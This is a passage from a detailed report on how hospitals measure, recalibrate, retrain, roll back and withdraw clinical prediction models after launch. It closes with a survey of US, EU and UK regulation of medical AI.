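A deterioration alert that introduces a new treatment belongs in the last row, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. Most hospital treatments fit the table less well, because clinicians were already giving them to some patients but not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work, so a hospital shouldn't use the table to test a sepsis alert.

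They also prove that a model whose predicted risks are calibrated both before and after launch either did not change who got treated or changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Such a model may still be useful for planning beds, but it has not improved treatment decisions. In the deterioration example, the benefit is the drop from the predicted 35% to the recorded 17.5%.

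The training data can also include decisions to stop treatment. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of an intensive-care model that learns to associate switching off the ventilator with death. A hospital should be especially careful with any model that could lead clinicians to give less care, and should track deaths and treatment rates among the patients the model scores as hopeless.

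### Withholding alerts from a random few

The most direct way to learn what happens without alerts is to hide the model's output for a random subset of patients. The main assumption is that clinicians treat these patients as they would if the model didn't exist. This assumption can fail if staff take the absence of an alert as reassurance, so the screen should say that no score is available.

The hospital can estimate the harm from hiding the output. In the deterioration example, measuring sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 patients who deteriorate, so the hospital would have to hide the output for about 810 patients. Alerts would have prevented about 28 deteriorations among them. Hiding alerts only for a random sample of flagged patients would do less harm, since unflagged patients get no alert anyway. The hospital could measure the PPV to within 10 points by hiding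 88 alerts, which would lead to about 15 preventable deteriorations. It could then calculate sensitivity by combining this PPV with the outcomes of unflagged patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that it is not enough to look at flagged patients whom clinicians decided not to treat. Clinicians may have made that decision because the patients looked well.

Retraining a model takes more patients than measuring its accuracy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that aspirin can help prevent. They estimated that for a population with 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the best number to hold out was about 10,000, or 2.6%. Under their assumptions, this number grows roughly with the square root of the population. A hospital with 4,000 pregnancies would therefore have to hold out about 1,000, or a quarter, so this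 kind of retraining suits a national program better than a single hospital.

The ethical objection to hold-out sets is that doctors would be withholding useful information from some patients for the benefit of others. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) adds that asking for consent doesn't solve this, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. The hospital also can't appeal to uncertainty about whether the model helps, because that uncertainty is gone once it has shown that the model helps, and there is no reason to use a model that doesn't.

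Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a held-out group, errors in the updated score affect the whole population, and that held-out patients keep access to every treatment and to their doctor's judgment. Chislett and colleagues find this reply persuasive only for some models. They think a held-out group could be acceptable for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission within a year, because doctors have time to act and other information to use. They consider a held-out group for the Epic Sepsis Model a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because a missed warning could quickly be fatal.

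A hospital can avoid much of this conflict by collecting the data during a randomized launch, before anyone knows whether the alerts help. It can also randomize a treatment that is in short supply. Michigan Medicine randomly chose which discharged patients would get a follow-up phone call, and used the results to compare Epic's readmission model with LACE, its existing, simpler score. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) reports that the university's ethics board classed this as quality improvement and waived consent. Randomizing the calls let the team making them keep working, whereas pausing the program would have left it idle.

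The usual analysis uses only the patients who got no call. Chen and colleagues also included those who did, giving each a weight based on the estimated risk of readmission without a call and the estimated effect of the call. With 200 patients, this method had an 80% chance of detecting that Epic's model ranked patients better than LACE, while the usual analysis needed more than 1,000 patients for the same chance. The smaller sample depends on good estimates of risk and treatment effect, so a hospital should check those first.

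### Counting treatment in the label

Another remedy is to count a patient as a true case if they deteriorated or received treatment to prevent it. This assumes that clinicians treat only patients who would otherwise have deteriorated. If they treated all 200 flagged patients in the example, the PPV would be 100% and sensitivity 87%, even though 130 of those patients did not need treatment. The Sepsis-3 label, which depends partly on treatment, has a similar weakness.

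Counting treatment as a success takes little extra work because hospitals already record most treatments, but unnecessary treatments could count too. This is an ethical problem because patients could suffer side effects from treatment they didn't need. Hospitals could partly address it by having clinicians who haven't seen the alerts judge whether a sample of treated patients needed treatment, though these reviews would add back much of the work this method saves.

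Developers sometimes make treatment an input to the model instead, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this can make the problem worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk, and its predictions will then be even further from the recorded outcomes. The method works only if the model includes every factor that influences both treatment and outcome.

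### Modelling the untreated outcome

A hospital can instead estimate how many deteriorations the alerts prevented and add them back. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that this is the right comparison for the sepsis alert TREWS because the target is defined as the risk of septic shock under standard care alone, which nobody observes once a patient gets extra treatment.

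Ansari and colleagues estimate the number of events that treatment prevented after launch and subtract the number it was already preventing before. In the example, suppose the alerts led clinicians to treat 200 additional patients and treatment lowered their risk by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The alerts then prevented 35 deteriorations, so

corrected PPV = (35 + 35) / 200 = 35%

corrected sensitivity = (35 + 35) / (65 + 35) = 70%.

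The calculated PPV is only as accurate as the estimated treatment effect. If the hospital thought treatment lowered risk by 25 percentage points, it would calculate a PPV of 42.5% and might keep a model that had got worse. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, analysts must account for everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and they can't prove that they have. They also need some untreated patients who are similar to the treated ones. Chen and colleagues note that many hospitals treat everyone above a fixed score, which leaves no such patients.

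This approach doesn't withhold alerts from anyone, so the ethical concern is that patients may be relying on a model whose apparent safety depends on an assumption that can't be tested. The hospital can reduce that risk by repeating the calculation with a range of plausible treatment effects and by checking the results against any randomized data it has. The work requires skilled analysts and a record of who received which treatment, which Chislett and colleagues say most UK healthcare settings can't supply. Ansari and colleagues' version also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

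### Comparing with sites that don't use the tool

A hospital group can show the model's alerts at some sites and run it unseen at others, then use the unseen scores to measure how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. Applying that result to the sites that show alerts assumes that both sets of sites have similar patients, equipment, usual care and labels, which is doubtful because hospitals differ. The group also has to maintain a data feed at sites that get no benefit from the model. With only a few sites, the two sets can be poorly matched even if they are assigned at random.

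The objection to giving the tool to only some sites is that a patient's care then depends on where they live, which Chislett and colleagues call a "postcode lottery". But everyone at the same site gets the same care, and doctors never have to go without a score for one patient that they can see for another. If the group staggers the launch, the waiting sites also get the tool later.

Such a comparison can also show whether patients do better. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing caregivers' access to the model for this purpose. But as Ansari and colleagues point out, outcomes alone don't show whether the model is accurate.

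For a slow outcome such as admission within a year, a small held-out group gives the clearest measure of accuracy. For an urgent one such as sepsis, a hospital is better off using data from a randomized launch, and later combining modelling with results from other sites. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a randomized test for first checking whether a model's predictions are changing outcomes at all, which is simpler than measuring accuracy. The result can change as clinicians gain or lose trust in the model, so the paper also explains how to repeat the test at intervals.

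### Tools that are little affected

Acting on a model's output doesn't change whether an X-ray showed a fracture, a brain scan showed bleeding, or an AI-written note contained an error. A reviewer can check the note against the recording. For these tasks, a hospital can usually measure accuracy after launch without estimating what would have happened if clinicians hadn't acted on the output.

The output can still influence who gets a definitive test, which Feng and colleagues call verification bias. Suppose 100 patients have subtle fractures and the model flags 80 of them. All 80 get a CT scan that confirms the fracture, but only five of the other 20 come back in pain and get one. Recorded sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%, instead of the true 80%. The output can also sway the person who assigns the label, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes keeping assessors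 unaware of the model's predictions when the outcome depends on judgment. For the fracture model, the blind second reading already used in monitoring helps with both problems, provided the hospital offers a CT scan to any patient whose unflagged X-ray looks doubtful.

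## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing the model

The possible remedies are the same whether a model does poorly in a hospital's first local test or passes it and gets worse later. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI that reads heart scans, advises finding the precise cause before choosing a remedy. The hospital should then pick the lightest remedy that deals with the cause, because heavier ones change more of the model and need data from more patients to carry out and test. The patient numbers below are rough guides.

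| Remedy | Fault it cures | Local data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the data feed | Missing, late or wrongly coded inputs | A few test cases from each source, without labels |
| Move the threshold | Too many or too few alerts from a model that ranks patients well | About 60 to 250 patients with the condition, to measure sensitivity |
| Recalibrate | Predicted risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | About 100 to 200 patients with the condition |
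| Fine-tune (train the existing model further on local data) | Poor ranking because local scans or records look different | More than recalibration, plus separate patients for testing |
| Retrain | A changed relation between the inputs and the condition | About 500 patients with the condition for a simple risk score, and far more for an image reader |
| Replace | Poor ranking that the hospital can't repair | A full local test of the new model |
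| Withdraw | Danger, no workable repair, or no further need for the model | None |

These responses are listed by the effort they take, not by the order in which to try them. If patients may be in danger, the hospital should switch the model off before looking for the cause.

A remedy can be simple, as it was for two of the 17 image models that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiologists. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that a model for mapping nerve fibers in the brain suddenly stopped receiving scans because the description attached to them had changed and the routing software no longer recognized them. Staff updated the routing rule and did not change the model. Another model, which outlines arteries in the neck and brain, began to fail often after Mayo installed a new type of CT scanner. The size of the images caused the failures, rather than the scanner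 itself. Mayo stopped sending the model images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and started building a new model for those images.

After launch, the hospital also has to account for the effect of its own alerts. If the alerts prevent deteriorations, recalibrating or retraining on the resulting records will make the model understate risk. The first local test avoids this problem because nobody has acted on the model's output yet.

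### Shifting and stretching the predicted risks

Moving the threshold changes which patients trigger an alert but leaves their scores as they were. Recalibration changes the scores, which matters when clinicians see the predicted risk itself. It works on the log-odds of a risk p, which are ln(p/(1 − p)). The simplest version adds the same number, a, to every patient's log-odds:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds.

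The next version also multiplies by a slope, b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

*Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* calls these recalibration-in-the-large and logistic calibration. The hospital finds a and b by fitting the equation to local patients with known outcomes.

If the two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, the hospital can calculate a without any labeled patients. Suppose 7% of patients had the condition where the maker built the model and 2% have it locally. Then

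a = ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.07/0.93) = −3.892 + 2.587 = −1.305,

or about −1.31. A patient with a stated risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.386. The corrected log-odds are −2.691, which is a risk of 6.3%.

Now suppose the hospital collects outcomes and finds that the original predictions were also too extreme, with a = −1.9 and b = 0.8.

| Original risk | After the shift alone | After the shift and slope |
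|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 29% | 17% |

Neither version of recalibration changes the order of the patients (as long as b is positive), so the AUROC stays the same and a model that ranks patients poorly still does. For a tool that only raises alerts, recalibrating has the same effect as moving the threshold. If doctors want to act at a true risk of 10%, the hospital can apply the shift of −1.305 or raise the threshold on the original score to 29%, and the same patients will trigger an alert.

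*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a correction that needs only an estimate of the local disease rate. On 24 two-class imaging tasks, it cut the error rate by an average of 25%, and small mistakes in the estimated rate did little harm. The tests varied the disease rate by resampling the images, which kept the appearance of ill patients the same, as the correction assumes. Few developers seem to recalibrate, since only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets mentioned it.

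### When the disease rate gives the wrong correction

The shift of −1.31 is right only if ill patients look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients do too. If the local rate is lower because the patients are younger, and the model uses age, its predictions will already be lower. Subtracting 1.31 as well would count the age difference twice. This correction is also wrong under concept shift, when the relation between signs and disease has changed.

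Correcting a score by the change in the outcome rate can move its predictions in the wrong direction. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from 14 answers to a 2015 survey of US school students and applied it to later surveys. The share of students reporting a suicide attempt rose from 8.6% in 2015 to 9.5% in 2023. A correction based on those two rates would have raised every student's predicted log-odds by about 0.11. But the score already overestimated risk in 2023, and the log-odds needed to be lowered by about 0.15. More students gave answers linked to suicide attempts, but the students who gave them reported fewer attempts than the score predicted.

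A hospital should therefore check the corrected risks against local patients' outcomes. If the errors differ between kinds of patient, no single shift or slope will remove them. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that researchers might then have to re-estimate the effects of individual predictors, which is a form of retraining.

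### How many patients an update needs

Retraining a model on too few patients can make it worse. Ma and colleagues repeatedly updated their score using samples of 250 to 4,000 students from each later survey. With 250 students, of whom about 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, re-estimating the whole model lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. A simple shift did better in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

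The shift needed more than 250 students to be dependable. It produced good calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 students, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000 students (157 to 225 attempts). In 2021 the original score was still well calibrated, and updating it mainly added random error. The data came from anonymous surveys of teenagers with a complex sampling design, so the numbers for hospital patients may differ.

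*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) found the same pattern in a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The study simulated updating the model every quarter from 2010 to 2015, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter.

| Quarterly update | Numbers re-estimated | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal is 1) |
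|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Shift | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Shift and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Retrain on the latest quarter | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Retrain on the latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

After retraining on one quarter's data, the predicted risks had almost no relation to who died. On these two measures, retraining on eight quarters' data, with about 480 deaths, only made the model as good as it would have been without retraining. The shift did improve the average predicted risk, which had become too high as the death rate fell from 17.8% to 13.2%.

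A shift alone is less likely to be enough for a model developed from little data. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* explains that such a model was probably fitted to chance patterns, which make its predictions too extreme. The hospital would then need to adjust at least the slope as well.

### Building models that travel better

Makers can also try to prevent these problems by training on data from several hospitals, but this can backfire if the diagnosis is more common at some hospitals than others, as in the pneumonia experiment described earlier. Adding a new hospital's data to the training set can restore accuracy there and still leave the model close to chance at the next one. A buyer should ask how the model performed at each hospital when the maker left that hospital's data out of training.

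Another approach is to make the images, or the model's response to them, more alike. Extra training on matching tissue patches did this for the pathology foundation models described earlier, although it worsened calibration for several of them. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* adjusts the model's output instead, so that scores from a new scanner line up with those from the old one. This method needs no labels, and in a simulated software update that sharpened the images, it quickly restored the intended balance of sensitivity and specificity. However, it can also remove real differences between groups of patients, such as the higher scores that should be expected if the new scanner serves a cancer clinic.

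Local training can greatly improve a model's performance. At the three German hospitals in the silent-run study, models trained on a hospital's own patients ranked those patients much better than models from the other hospitals did. For the eye-disease model described earlier, retraining only the part that maps the layers of the eye removed most of the errors on a new scanner.

Some newer methods try to prepare a model for changes that haven't happened yet. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ADAPT. It fits a separate model to each past year and to the current one, then considers mixtures of these models that still work acceptably on current patients, treating each mixture as a possible future. ADAPT chooses the model that does best in the worst of those futures.

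The test of ADAPT used past records from Mass General Brigham to predict suicide attempts within a year among patients with mental health diagnoses. The loss in the table is the percentage by which an eight-year-old model's advantage over random guessing falls short of a newly trained model's. A 7.7% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.02.

| Training method | AUROC in the same year | Loss after eight years | Average AUROC at Duke in 2020 |
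|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% | 0.800 |
| All years up to the present, pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% | 0.771 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | Over 17% | 0.758 |
| Maximin, which guards against the worst case only | 0.730 | 5.2% | 0.730 |

Maximin's accuracy fell the least over time but was the lowest to begin with, so a buyer should also ask how accurate a durable model was at the start. ADAPT did well on both starting accuracy and durability. The study measured only how well the models ranked patients by risk, and it used 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, so it doesn't show whether the predicted risks would be correct in practice.

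An earlier study, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested a different method on a sepsis model for intensive care, with less encouraging results. The original model was trained on records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its original period. A model adapted using 1,500 unlabeled recent records missed about as many cases as one trained in the ordinary way on records up to 2016.

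### One common model or a version for each hospital

A locally tuned model may do worse elsewhere because tuning fits it more closely to patterns specific to one hospital. This does no harm while the hospital uses the model only on its own patients, but it becomes a problem when the hospital merges with another, changes its records system or shares the model with a sister site.

The larger problem with local fine-tuning is upkeep. If ten hospitals each fine-tune a model, there are ten versions to test, monitor and retest after every update from the maker, and the maker's published results don't apply exactly to any of them. A small hospital may not have enough patients to tune a model safely or to notice if tuning has made it worse. A shared model lets hospitals pool their evidence and spot faults together. But it can be less accurate, as the German results suggest, although those results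 came from comparing local models with models from one other hospital, not with a model trained on data from all three.

For most hospitals, the best compromise is a shared model with a local threshold and, if clinicians see the predicted risks, a local shift or slope adjustment to them. This adds one to three numbers per site, which are easy to record and undo. Fine-tuning makes sense when the shared model ranks local patients poorly and the hospital has enough data to show that the tuned version does better. For imaging models, it may be enough to tune the part that handles the local scanner and keep the diagnostic part the same at every hospital, as in the eye-disease example.

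### Updates that harm some patients

Suppose 100 patients have a condition, and the old version of a model flags 80 of them while the new version flags 85. The new version may have flagged 15 patients the old one missed, but missed 10 the old one flagged. If most of those 10 come from one ward or ethnic group, the update has harmed that group while raising the overall detection rate. Clinicians who have learned to rely on the model for such patients may not notice that it now misses more of them.

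The average gain is also uncertain. With 15 cases newly detected and 10 newly missed, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 15.

More extensive updates are more likely to change which patients the model flags. When Ma and colleagues updated their score for 2021, shifting it kept nearly the same students in the top 10%, but retraining changed the ranking. The chest X-ray models that developers retrained to avoid shortcuts became more accurate overall but tended to miss a second condition when one was already present.

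*PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating every pre-deployment test whenever anyone refines the model. The hospital can run both versions on the same past patients and have clinicians review the cases where they disagree, sorted by subgroup, scanner and ward. It can then run the new version without showing clinicians the results while they keep using the old one. It should decide beforehand how many cases caught by the old version the new one may miss, both overall and in each important group.

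The same applies to updates from the maker, including those the FDA has approved in advance under a change-control plan. The contract should require a version number, notice of every change, enough time to test each change, and continued access to the old version. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that each update needs a named approver, an audit trail and a rollback plan. It also recommends investigating the cause of a shift in the data before retraining the model, rather than retraining automatically after every shift.

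### Switching off, falling back and restoring

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The hospital has to save that version together with its threshold, recalibration and input codes, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. Rollback works if the update caused the fault. If a new scanner or laboratory kit caused it, the old version will probably fail too, and the hospital needs a way to work without the model.

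Mayo's artery model shows how much work losing a model can add. When the model worked, specialists typically finished a case in 19 minutes. When it failed and they had to outline the arteries themselves, a case typically took 44 minutes. The model ran about 159 times a week, so if every run replaced manual work, losing it for a week would add about 66 hours of work. A model that fails slowly can be worse than no model, and this one often ran for more than an hour on large images before failing.

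A fallback plan should therefore include staff time, written instructions and regular practice, since clinicians can lose skills they no longer use. The screen should also show that the model is off, so that nobody takes the absence of an alert as reassurance.

Some hospitals now plan for withdrawal before launch. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders want the off switch designed before a tool goes live. Tarabichi of MetroHealth told HealthLeaders that the field has been much better at launching tools than at retiring them.

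The hospital needs to decide in advance who can stop and restart the model. For example, it could let one person stop the model but require more than one to restart it.

| Action | Who may take it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard the output for one patient | The treating clinician | Whenever it conflicts with their judgment |
| Stop the model at once on one unit | The senior nurse or doctor on duty | On suspicion of danger, without waiting for proof |
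| Suspend it across the hospital | The clinical lead for the model, or a deputy | When the fault may affect other units |
| Restore it | The clinical lead and the AI oversight committee together | After staff find the cause and the repaired model passes its tests again |

Stopping a useful model can also harm patients, so the clinical lead should review every stop within a day. If the alarm was false and neither the model nor its data has changed, the lead and one committee member could restore the model without a new test.

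### Why hospitals have switched models off

The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the average daily number of hospital patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

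Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14%, so the patients in hospital must also have been triggering more alerts. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the alerts may have correctly identified these patients as very ill. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, which might not have suited patients with COVID-19. Pausing the alerts was reasonable whether or not the model had become less accurate, because nurses could not keep up with them.

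Other hospitals have withdrawn models that they no longer needed. Mayo retired a model for outlining the prostate after changes to its computer systems cut off the supply of scans. Another model was already doing a similar job, so repairing the connection was not worthwhile. At UW Health in Wisconsin, a model predicted which days would be busy in one emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, report that the department became busier overall and increased its regular staffing, so it no longer had a call-in shift to fill.

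Nebraska Medicine stopped earlier, while piloting a tool for its cancer registry, the hospital's record of cancer cases. The tool was only about 80% accurate (Bruce, 2026, *The pilot we killed*). If about one answer in five is wrong and staff can't tell which, they have to check them all, and the tool saves little work.

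## What regulators and accreditors require, and what hospitals can do

Most of the testing and monitoring that hospitals should do is voluntary. Medical device laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require makers to show that a product is safe and works before they sell it. These laws generally don't require hospitals to measure the product's accuracy on their own patients.

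Hospitals already have to test some other products locally. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the US federal rules for medical laboratories, a laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared blood test must first confirm that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy and that the normal ranges suit its own patients. A pathology laboratory that reports results from an AI slide reader may have to do the same. No comparable federal rule covers AI tools that score sepsis risk or read chest X-rays.

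| Rule or scheme | Who it binds | Enforceable? | Accuracy test at each site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Makers | Yes | No |
| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Nobody | No | No |
| US anti-discrimination rule, as issued in 2024 | Hospitals that take federal money | Yes | No |
| EU medical device rules | Mainly makers | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Makers and hospitals | For most AI medical devices, from August 2, 2028 | No |
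| NHS safety standard DCB0160 | NHS organizations in England | Yes | No, but each deployment needs a safety assessment |
| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals that apply | Only by loss of the certificate | It certifies hospitals, not products |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | Sites that apply | Only by loss of accreditation | Pilot begins in 2027 |

### What US law asks of makers and hospitals

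FDA clearance applies to a product at any hospital that uses it within the limits on its label, such as age groups or scanners. This makes it awkward to deal with a device that works at some hospitals and fails at others. A full recall would take it away from hospitals where it works, while doing nothing would leave patients at risk where it fails. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, Thomas Radman asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. According to the FDA's summary, the speaker, Dr. Dreyer, suggested that the agency consider giving local users "deployer" responsibilities and said that site-specific validation belonged in the discussion. Deployer responsibilities would avoid the choice between a full recall and doing nothing, but the FDA has not adopted them.

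A maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks. It can cover changes for a single site, such as adjusting a threshold to local scanners, as well as changes to every copy of the product. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A buyer should ask to see the plan, because it shows which updates can arrive without further FDA review. A hospital that alters a cleared device itself, outside any plan, may take on some of the maker's legal duties.

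In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole lifetime. Finalizing it is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will still be advice, because makers may meet the law in other ways. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the American College of Radiology objected that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring after a product goes on sale, and that it doesn't clearly set out mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, an earlier article, argued that recurrent monitoring of local performance should be central, but no FDA rule yet generally requires it.

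Device law doesn't cover many risk scores or most note-writing tools. It does cover software that analyzes medical images, which can't qualify for the exclusion for decision-support software. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association asks the FDA to confirm that any monitoring standards won't apply to decision-support and administrative tools. It argues that hospitals often need such a tool for only about six months, and that extra requirements could delay it. This concern is reasonable for small, temporary projects, but a tool's legal category is a poor guide to its risk. The AI-drafted notes at UC Davis, for example, sometimes contained dangerous errors.

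A 2024 anti-discrimination rule from the US health department applied to hospitals that take federal money, whether or not a tool was a medical device. It required them to look for decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs and, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital could comply without measuring a model's accuracy in each group, and the duty to search didn't clearly cover a model that uses none of these inputs but still works worse for one group.

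### The argument over generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked the public, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including language models. The paper is not draft guidance. It changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue the main guidance.

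The paper would rate each function on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, to recommending an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second measures the harm that could come from relying on a wrong output. A tool that explains a blood result would rank low on the first scale, and one that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank at the top of both.

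Testing would have two stages, which the FDA compares to the training and licensing of doctors. The first, benchmarking, would use fixed tests that anyone can repeat. The second, clinical confirmation, could use past patients' data, simulated patients, clinicians' reviews, a prospective study or "shadow deployment" (a silent run). In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers these methods reasonable and says they have precedents in other kinds of device. The maker would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the language model inside it.

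These stages resemble what a careful hospital would do, but the maker would carry them out to get its product onto the market. A successful shadow deployment in Boston would be useful evidence for a rural hospital in Montana, but it would not show that the Montana hospital's data feed works or that its patients are similar to those in Boston.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. According to Lenz, that monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for falling performance. She thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing procedures, but that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She says the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

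Accepting weaker evidence at the start is sensible only if somebody monitors the products afterward. If makers can't see how their products perform inside hospitals, and small hospitals have nobody to check, patients would face more uncertainty without the monitoring meant to protect them. The FDA should therefore settle who will collect the data before it accepts weaker evidence.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments came in, with widely differing advice. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the tools' safety and performance because the groups see those companies as best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for oversight in proportion to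 risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include both device makers and health systems, supports the two scales in principle but fears that the FDA will turn them into a new classification system. If a small difference in a product's description led to much heavier requirements, makers would design products to avoid those requirements rather than to reduce risk. The Chamber also wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, instead of a general judgment of "competency". Models' uneven results on altered exam questions support the Chamber on this point.

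The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when a silent run would produce evidence reliable enough for a review. These examples would also help hospitals plan their own silent runs.

After an FDA committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

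### The European dates and duties

The EU's AI Act covers both "providers", who supply an AI system, and "deployers", who use one (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A hospital is usually a deployer. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider.

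Article 26 comes closest to requiring local validation in its rule on input data. A hospital that controls the data going into the system must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This might lead a hospital to compare its scanners with those the maker tested, but it doesn't require the hospital to find out how many cancers the model misses in its own patients.

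These duties have two starting dates, depending on the type of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026, postponed both. The duties now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. They apply to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, from August 2, 2028, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains.

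Most medical AI therefore falls under the August 2028 date. A device counts as high-risk if the EU device rules require an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says this applies to the vast majority of AI devices. Some simple devices that makers can certify themselves may not count as high-risk. Systems for triaging emergency patients are an exception to the 2028 date because they are on the Act's stand-alone list. A hospital with such a tool should plan for December 2027 unless its lawyers conclude otherwise.

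Device makers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, complained that industrial AI was exempted from the high-risk rules and medical devices were not. Makers will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules, although the European Commission can waive requirements that duplicate each other. This could change under a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, which would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

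The technical standards are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until more are ready, a hospital can't rely on a maker's claim that its product meets the AI Act standards. The hospital can already write the Article 26 duties into its own procedures, since staff need the same logs and oversight to monitor a model.

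### British plans

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is rethinking its rules for AI. In September 2025 it set up a national commission of clinicians, companies and patient representatives to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. It also runs AI Airlock, a program in which makers try out products under MHRA supervision. In October 2026, British and American officials discussed efforts to create frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. These plans give hospitals no new duties yet.

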